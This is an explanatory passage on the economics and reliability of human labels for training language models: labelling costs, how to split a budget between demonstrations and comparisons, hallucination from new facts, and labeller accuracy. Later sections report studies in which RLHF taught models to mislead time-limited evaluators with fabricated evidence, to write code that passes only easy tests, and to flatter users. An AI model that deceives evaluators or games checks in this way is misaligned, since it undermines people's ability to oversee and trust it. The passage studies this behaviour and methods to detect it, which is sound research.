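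By 2024, labelling was clearly a major expense, probably comparable to the cost of the final training runs of leading models. Zhu and Kang's evidence doesn't establish that labelling cost more than all the computing used to develop those models.

### What much larger datasets would cost

The table shows the cost of datasets of three sizes, assuming a constant price per comparison. The last row is for an expert who earns $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each comparison, before the supplier's share.

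| Price per comparison | 10,000 comparisons | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.67 | $6,700 | $670,000 | $67 million |
| $1.30 | $13,000 | $1.3 million | $130 million |
| $25 (expert) | $250,000 | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

A large laboratory could have afforded 100 million ordinary comparisons and found enough people to make them. At one minute per comparison, the work would take about 1.7 million hours, or 56 hours per person for a workforce of 30,000. None of the datasets described so far comes near that size. Laboratories may have expected too little benefit from so many ordinary comparisons, or had better uses for the money, including model-generated labels at a cent or two each.

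At 15 minutes each, 100 million expert comparisons would take 25 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 12,500 experts. A laboratory would also need experts in the right fields, because a tax lawyer can't do a chemist's comparisons.

Small teams run out of time much sooner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. At that rate, a million comparisons would take six to ten years.

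Written answers are harder to scale. The school mathematics solutions that Raghavendra and colleagues used for training average 457 characters, or about 114 tokens at roughly four characters per token. A billion tokens would require nearly 9 million such solutions, which would cost $4.4 million to $8.8 million at $0.50 to $1.00 each, and that is cheap for careful writing. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would take 750,000 hours to write at 1,000 words an hour. That work would cost $15 million at $20 an hour, or $75 million at $100.

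A billion tokens is also very little for pretraining. GPT-3 trained on 300 times as much text, and paying people to write that much would have cost at least $1.3 billion at the lowest of these prices. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Kandpal and Raffel use this to argue that developers should compensate the people whose writing they use. It also shows why post-training, which relied on paid human labels, could not grow as pretraining had, since developers seldom pay the writers of pretraining text.

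### How to split a fixed budget

Most developers have to split a limited budget between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, covering summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. For budgets of up to 20,000 examples, they tried spending all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons for DPO. They first assumed that both kinds of example cost the same.

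With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, spending a larger share on comparisons generally worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on demonstrations. A developer who chose the wrong split could therefore pay four times as much for the same result.

Demonstrations were still necessary. As described earlier, DPO without any SFT did poorly on mathematics, and spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT first fixed this. The base model's answers averaged 289 characters. After training on 10,000 comparisons alone, they averaged 568 characters but often rambled through several steps without solving the problem. With 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 comparisons, they averaged 446 characters, close to the length of the training examples, and the model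 solved more problems.

The two kinds of label may have different prices, so Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the analysis with demonstrations costing from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. At most of these prices, spending more on comparisons after some initial SFT was still best. The exceptions were when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

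Wang and colleagues tested how precise the split needs to be on the same four tasks, using models of up to 14 billion parameters and GRPO as well as DPO. On most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the possible range of splits gave at least 90% of the best performance. This share generally grew as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. The result is reassuring for developers who can't afford to search for the best split, but a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, one that gives 72% also counts as near-optimal.

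The two studies are compatible, partly because Wang and colleagues did not test the finding that SFT alone works best below 1,000 examples. They left budgets below 5,000 out of their main analysis because results at that size were noisy. For larger budgets, they suggest trying five splits on a small model and choosing the middle of the range that works. When they applied this rule to their existing runs, the chosen split was within 5% of the best for the larger model in 94% of cases.

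Both studies trained and tested models on one task at a time, but an assistant has to handle many. Much of the data for mathematics and instruction following also came from models, so the evidence about human labels comes mainly from the other two tasks.

Banerjee and colleagues found that buying a small set of human comparisons and training on it can make a model worse. They used each comparison twice, first training the model to imitate the preferred summary and then running DPO on the pair. Before this training, an automated judge preferred a Qwen model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, worth about $300, that fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to get back to the starting point, and 12,000 raised the figure to 53%. They think the small dataset damaged the model's existing skill before there was enough data to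 improve it. Two other models could hardly summarise before training, so they had no such skill to lose, but they barely improved until the budget reached $13,000.

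## What imitating human answers can and cannot teach

Buying more demonstrations makes sense only if a model can still learn from them. Many researchers believe that a model trained to copy people's answers can at best do as well as those people. This limit follows from assumptions that often fail in practice. When they do hold, a laboratory whose model already writes as well as its labellers gains nothing from more of their answers, however cheap they are.

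### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has four premises:

- The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer with the same probability as the demonstrators do.
- In use, the model draws its answers with those probabilities.
- Demonstrators are no more likely to answer the prompts they are good at than any others.
- The model has no other source of knowledge or skill.

Suppose three labellers write answers that earn average scores of 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. A model that imitates all three equally often will average about 6.3. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that the imitator's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's. Under these assumptions, the best demonstrator's score is a loose upper limit, because the model only reaches the average.

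According to *Llama 2*, the writing of Meta's annotators varied a great deal, and the fine-tuned model learned the whole range, including the poorly written answers. Meta thought the skill of its best writers capped the model's performance. When it checked 180 handwritten answers against samples from the model, the samples were often as good, which helped persuade it to move its annotators from writing answers to comparing them. But the model may still have been improving, and Meta didn't keep adding demonstrations to find out.

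Given enough data, the premise about the loss holds. Each of the other three can fail.

### Models that outplay their chess teachers

A setting called temperature can adjust the learned probabilities a model uses to draw its answers. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely option.

Suppose 40% of labellers know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the rest are split evenly among six other cities. A model that has learned these proportions is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near zero it always gives the most common answer, Canberra, so the scattered errors disappear. If the other 60% all say Sydney, however, lowering the temperature makes the model worse, because near zero it always says Sydney.

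Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules or the board positions. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

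At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. (The paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the first model.) At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the players it was trained on. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the model avoided a blunder that a single player might have made.

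The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. The stronger players' moves also varied less in the positions the team could compare, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. The team stresses that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

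In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger effect with invented facts, which no model could have learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, independently of the others. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

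Real people's errors are rarely independent, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. But a model can also surpass the people it imitates if they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each score 1 in their own field and 0.2 in the other's. If half the prompts are legal and half medical, each averages 0.6. A model that imitates them also averages 0.6 if the prompts are assigned at random, but it averages 1 if the lawyer answers all the legal prompts and the doctor all the medical ones. This works without lowering the temperature, and it gives laboratories a good reason to match prompts to labellers' expertise.

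Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might combine facts from different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born, even though neither expert could.

It is hard to tell how much assistants gain from this kind of voting. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered only about 13,000 prompts, so the model could seldom learn from several people's answers to the same question. It would have had to combine answers to similar prompts instead. The chess models had a similar limitation, because most positions after about the 16th move occur only once in the data, but they still generalised.

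The least realistic premise is that the model has no other source of knowledge. A base model has trained on far more text than any labeller could read. A labeller's clear answer about cooking can teach it to answer clearly about chemistry that the labeller never studied. The ceiling therefore matters most for abilities that the base model lacks and has to learn from the demonstrations.

### How a correct answer can teach a model to make things up

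Correct demonstrations can do harm when they supply knowledge the model lacks. Suppose a labeller answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", and the base model doesn't know this. Training can lower the loss by storing this one fact, or by making the model more likely to name a specific place whenever a question asks for one. The second change affects every such question, including those to which the model doesn't know the answer. A labeller who knows the fact and one who guesses produce the same sort of text, so the loss doesn't train the model to tell them apart.

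Researchers had suspected this for some time before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short factual questions drawn from the database Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They took its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time, and classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. By this test, the model did not know 36% of the facts.

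The team then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, and fell to 38.8% by 50 passes.

Training sets with only one kind of fact show where the losses came from.

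| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts the base model always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right in the model's most likely answers | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right in its most likely answers | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

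After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions that the base model had reliably got right. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the unknown facts did little damage until it had learned them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from the mixed training sets, accuracy at the best stopping point hardly changed, but accuracy after 50 passes improved.

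The damage also spread to other types of question. Training on locations the model did not know could make it worse at naming a company's founder. This suggests it had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, rather than merely confusing one place with another.

The team found further support by replacing the training answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Out of all the questions, it was right on about 36%, wrong on 22% and declined to answer the rest. The model trained with ordinary labels was right on 43% and wrong on 57%, so the new labels removed more than half of the errors but also lost some correct answers. After 50 passes through the training data, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%.

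These experiments cover one model and answers of a few words, and most developers would use far fewer than 50 passes. The results are consistent with related work, though. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model on text the base model had written and another on text written with the help of retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, even though its training text was presumably better informed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work showing that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

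This finding complicates a laboratory's plans to improve its models beyond their current limits by hiring experts. The more an expert's answer goes beyond what the base model knows, the greater the risk that it teaches the model to assert things it doesn't know. The best training set in the table consisted of facts that the model could recall only some of the time, so demonstrations seem most useful when they make existing knowledge easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by keeping its demonstrations consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

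### Whether a thousand examples are enough

A small number of demonstrations may be enough if they mainly bring out what a model already knows. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. The researchers took 750 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves in a consistent style.

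Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF, in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58% and GPT-4 in 43%. These figures include ties, and the assistants started from different base models, so they are weak evidence of how much the demonstrations helped. A better comparison is with a model that Zhou and colleagues trained from the same LLaMA base model on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of model-written answers. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to that model's.

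In further tests, ChatGPT graded a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a scale of 1 to 6. Choosing demonstrations for quality raised the average grade by half a point, and varied prompts worked better than only "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many demonstrations, from the same source and with the same quality filter, did not improve the grades.

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversation. LIMA's demonstrations each contained one question and one answer, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so they must have brought out an ability it already had.

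In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), for which they fine-tuned smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But on standard tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the training data covered the task heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou's team that the base model matters most. But their result weakens the evidence for LIMA, because crowdworkers' preferences are a poor measure of a model's ability if style can win them over.

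The hypothesis holds up less well on tests with checkable answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better for school mathematics and for questions that require several steps of reasoning. If working step by step also counts as a format, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, the definition is so broad that it is hard to think of a result that would count against the hypothesis.

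The effect of the amount of training data depends heavily on the base model. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on worked mathematical solutions and tested them on six sets of problems.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 73.8 | 24.0 |
| About 102,000 | 74.8 | 53.2 |
| About 889,000 | 76.3 | 67.1 |

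Qwen gained only 2.5 points from almost 900 times as many demonstrations, presumably because it already had most of the skill. Llama, which scored 2.3 before fine-tuning, gained 43 points. Even for Qwen, the larger dataset left more room for improvement in later reinforcement learning. Curves fitted to the training runs put that room at an average of 9.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the smaller dataset.

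DeepSeek's models wrote these solutions. At 15 minutes each, people would have needed about 222,000 hours to write 889,000 of them. LIMA's method suits a laboratory that wants a capable base model to answer in a helpful style, but teaching a weaker model mathematics by imitation may take more demonstrations than the laboratory could reasonably pay people to write.

### Copying a method or copying its results

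A model that imitates its demonstrations well may still fail when the task changes slightly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24, using each exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

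A king is worth 10 under the training rule, so a correct answer for a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king is 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. The king is worth 13 under the test rule, and a correct answer is then 13 + 3 + 4 × 2. A model that has learned to read the rule and do the arithmetic can adapt to the new rule. But kings count as 10 in every demonstration, so a model can reach a low loss without using the rule.

Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. The reward came from a program that checked the answer, with no human comparisons. They ran a similar test on street navigation, training the model with compass directions and testing it with "left" and "right". The scores below are for the text versions of both tasks under the changed rules.

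| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (games solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Jiang and colleagues help explain the difference by showing that SFT is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The model receives 1/π(y | x) when it produces the demonstrated answer exactly, and nothing otherwise. If the model gives that answer a probability of 4%, the reward is 25. The equation (10 − 4 + 2) × 3 also solves the example under the training rule, but it gets no reward if the labeller wrote 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. A program that checks the arithmetic rewards both, so training encourages the model more strongly to learn what correct answers have in common.

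Chu and colleagues' title is broader than their evidence. They trained their model on one rule at a time, whereas FLAN, which was trained by SFT on dozens of types of task, improved on types it had never trained on. Varied demonstrations make it harder to do well by memorising. The reinforcement learning also benefited because the checking program identified the model's errors and let it try again. The gain under the changed card rule was about half a percentage point with one round of checking and 6 points with ten.

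Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. Without the initial SFT, every run on the card game failed, because the base model's output rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. DeepSeek succeeded without this step, using a different base model. Too much SFT was also a problem, because once a model had overfitted to the training rule, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

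Ding and colleagues' results on mathematics are more favourable to SFT. Qwen's best scores were 76.9 with SFT on the large dataset, 74.3 with reinforcement learning alone and 78.1 with one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the small Llama model, which probably solved too few problems to earn useful rewards. These tests used new problems but did not change the rules, so they don't contradict Chu and colleagues' finding. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT.

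## What human comparisons can and cannot tell

Comparisons can keep improving a model after demonstrations stop helping, but only while people can tell which answer is better. Labellers often disagree, sometimes because of mistakes and sometimes because their tastes differ. On difficult questions, many labellers can make the same mistake.

### From agreement to accuracy

A short calculation turns the 73% agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's labellers into an estimate of how often they were right. Assume that one answer in every pair is truly better, that each labeller picks it with probability p, and that labellers make their mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

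agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives p ≈ 0.84, so a single label is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three labellers are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Paying three labellers per comparison instead of one would cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7% but triple the cost. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

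Anthropic's figure of 63% is harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as agreement between annotators, but Bai and colleagues measured how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, on about 320 pairs. The two groups may not be equally accurate. If the researchers are right with probability r and the crowdworkers with probability c, then:

(2r − 1)(2c − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1 = 0.26

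The crowdworkers are right about 75% of the time if both groups are equally accurate, but only 63% of the time if the researchers are always right. Near-ties can't explain much of the disagreement, because the team had already dropped pairs where crowdworkers gave the weakest grade of preference. However, Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was atypical, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

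Anthropic put less effort than OpenAI into making labellers agree. It chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, and about 20 of them supplied some 80% of the data. Even so, the largest reward model trained on their choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This suggests that some of the crowdworkers' errors were random and that training averaged them out.

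Agreement also varies between tasks. Two members of Banerjee's team judged the same 50 pairs for each task, and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs. By the same formula, each of them would be right 89% of the time on helpfulness and 72% of the time on summaries. But with only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% figure is about 14 percentage points either way.

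The calculation treats every pair as equally difficult, so it overstates the labels' accuracy if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that 46% of pairs are obvious and people can only guess at the rest. Two people would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but a single label would be right only 73% of the time. A majority of three would be no more accurate, because three guesses are no better than one. If mistakes are independent, 84% is the highest average accuracy that fits OpenAI's agreement rate.

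Mistakes that labellers share are worse, because they raise agreement without raising accuracy. OpenAI's unscreened second group of labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group, but that doesn't make them better judges.

### When disagreement is not an error

Suppose that 84% of people prefer a cheerful answer, 16% prefer a dry one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, as often as two labellers who each make mistakes 16% of the time, so we can't tell from the agreement rate whether labellers disagree because of taste or mistakes. A majority vote of three can reduce errors, but when people differ in taste, as here, it cuts the dry answer's share of wins from 16% to 7%.

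What a developer should do about disagreement therefore depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a work of philosophy, distinguishes three purposes:

- Extension: labellers stand in for the developer, judging cases that the developer has no time to judge. If they disagree with the developer, they are wrong.
- Evidence: labellers tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks.
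- Authority: labellers have a right to decide because they represent the people affected, somewhat like a small legislature. This requires a random or representative sample, and a developer that has agreed to be bound by the result.

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected labellers partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgements. Coyne places Anthropic's assistant under evidence, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer specify which groups of labellers should decide a question and in what proportions.

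The table applies these purposes to a pair on which labellers split 84 to 16. The example questions are Coyne's.

| Purpose of the label | Example question | What to do with an 84–16 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Follow the developer's own view |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Take the majority, preferably of people with relevant knowledge |
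| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Record the split itself |
| Authority | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Apply a rule that people accept as fair, such as majority vote |

Instructions to labellers seldom make the purpose clear. OpenAI told its labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgement. Coyne suspects that this vagueness explains some of the disagreement in published datasets, because labellers are answering different questions. Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for each quality, with labellers and voting rules chosen to suit it. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts, as Coyne acknowledges.

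RLHF handles differences of taste poorly, even when the data records them, because a reward model gives each answer a single score. If most labellers prefer a cheerful answer, a policy trained on that score will give one to nearly everyone. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, or giving more weight to a minority's labels on text that particularly affects that group. They also concede that their own labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, did not represent the people who would use the model.

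### What labellers reward by mistake

Questions of fact usually have a right answer, and labellers' errors on them often go in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

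When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a true statement false. The team thinks that people form a first impression of an answer and then judge its details accordingly.

The team next tested whether an answer's tone affects how well people detect its errors. They gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, had crowdworkers look for errors, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the team each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

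| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers reported the fewest there, even though they were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles of instruction, so their figures for each style are rough. They were also testing their own hypothesis. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for the small sample to explain. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

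Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta had trained with RLHF, did sound more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. This is only preliminary evidence about the effect of RLHF, since the models differed in many other ways.

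Reward models can learn the same weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of answers written by Anthropic's researchers, and it chose the better answer 86% of the time. In the three cases where it was confidently wrong, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, sophisticated and misleading. One prompt was about how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologised for not knowing, while the worse one claimed to have searched Google and said there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs 250. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so a deliberately misleading answer written by a person may have been unlike anything in its training data. But Bai and colleagues had seen their crowdworkers make similar mistakes, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work. They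 had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

People can also mistake length for quality. Hosking's crowdworkers gave longer answers higher ratings until the answers became repetitive. This is reasonable up to a point, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Stiennon and colleagues had to correct for length before they could measure how much better their model's summaries were. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Both teams attribute this partly to ChatGPT's wordy style. Singhal and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment that training with a reward model built from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites,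 made answers longer but lowered their quality.

People also tend to reward agreement with their own views, and when a model learns to offer such agreement, researchers call it sycophancy. According to Hosking and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. The way developers collect comparisons may affect this. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, so a crowdworker with a mistaken belief could be judging a reply that endorsed it. OpenAI's labellers mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts and had less of a personal stake.

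### Training against a judge with little time

A policy can learn to exploit these mistakes, and its outputs may then fool both the reward model and people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

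The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on examples of these tasks, then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem.

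People then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators who judged reading answers had three minutes per question, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run tests. All earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers approved, before and after PPO |
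|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers in every case, but the share of correct answers barely rose. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. They were no less careful than before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

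The answers had changed in ways that made errors harder to find. Before PPO, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. One included a made-up quotation full of statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after PPO had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt, whose error was easy to see.

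Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them directly for correct answers. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The team took this as a sign that their training software worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, according to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the dispute. The reader was not persuaded.

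The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming experiment was already quite different from ordinary RLHF, because its reward came from two fixed tests rather than human comparisons. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in practice. The strength of the effect in a properly built system remains uncertain.

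### Why harder tasks need scarcer judges

Evaluators in the reading task had error rates above 40% even before PPO. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words. Reading one takes 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The correct answers had come from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Giving an evaluator enough time to read the passage would have cost at least five times as much.

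Labellers need expertise as well as time to judge answers on specialist subjects. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip answers they weren't qualified to judge. This kept bad labels out of the data but left it with less guidance on difficult subjects.

Many weak judges can replace a few good ones only if their mistakes are independent. Even then, it takes more than 50 people who are each right 60% of the time to match a majority vote of three experts who are each right 84% of the time. At $0.67 per comparison, the larger group could in principle still cost less than three experts at $25 each.

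People who trust an assertive tone will mostly trust the same wrong answer. When each person is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the result worse. With an error rate of 58.5%, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time. A laboratory therefore has to find people who can see the error, and fewer people can as the subject becomes more specialised and the answers more polished.

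### Helping people judge

A checklist is an inexpensive way to help raters. In Hosking's study, ratings from crowdworkers who first checked an answer for specific errors tracked those errors more closely than ratings from people without a checklist. But a checklist helps only with errors that people can find, and the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers were already using one.

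Another approach is to have a model look for errors and let a person judge whether the errors it reports are real. Confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. Few people would notice what is wrong with the account of the electoral college, but anyone can look up the number of electors once a critic has questioned it. Suppose that a programmer working alone finds 40% of serious bugs, a critic model points out 60%, and the programmer confirms 90% of those. If the critic's chance of catching a bug doesn't depend on whether the programmer would have found it alone, together they find about 72%. The critic will also raise false alarms, which take time to dismiss and may lead the programmer to reject sound code.

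McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI developed critics of this kind and reported in 2024 that they help catch bugs in model-written code. Researchers have also tried splitting a task into parts that are easier to judge, generating test cases, and having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

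The helper may be persuasive but wrong. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on a model's convincing but incorrect explanations. A debate offers some protection that a single critic does not, because the opposing model can win by exposing a false argument.

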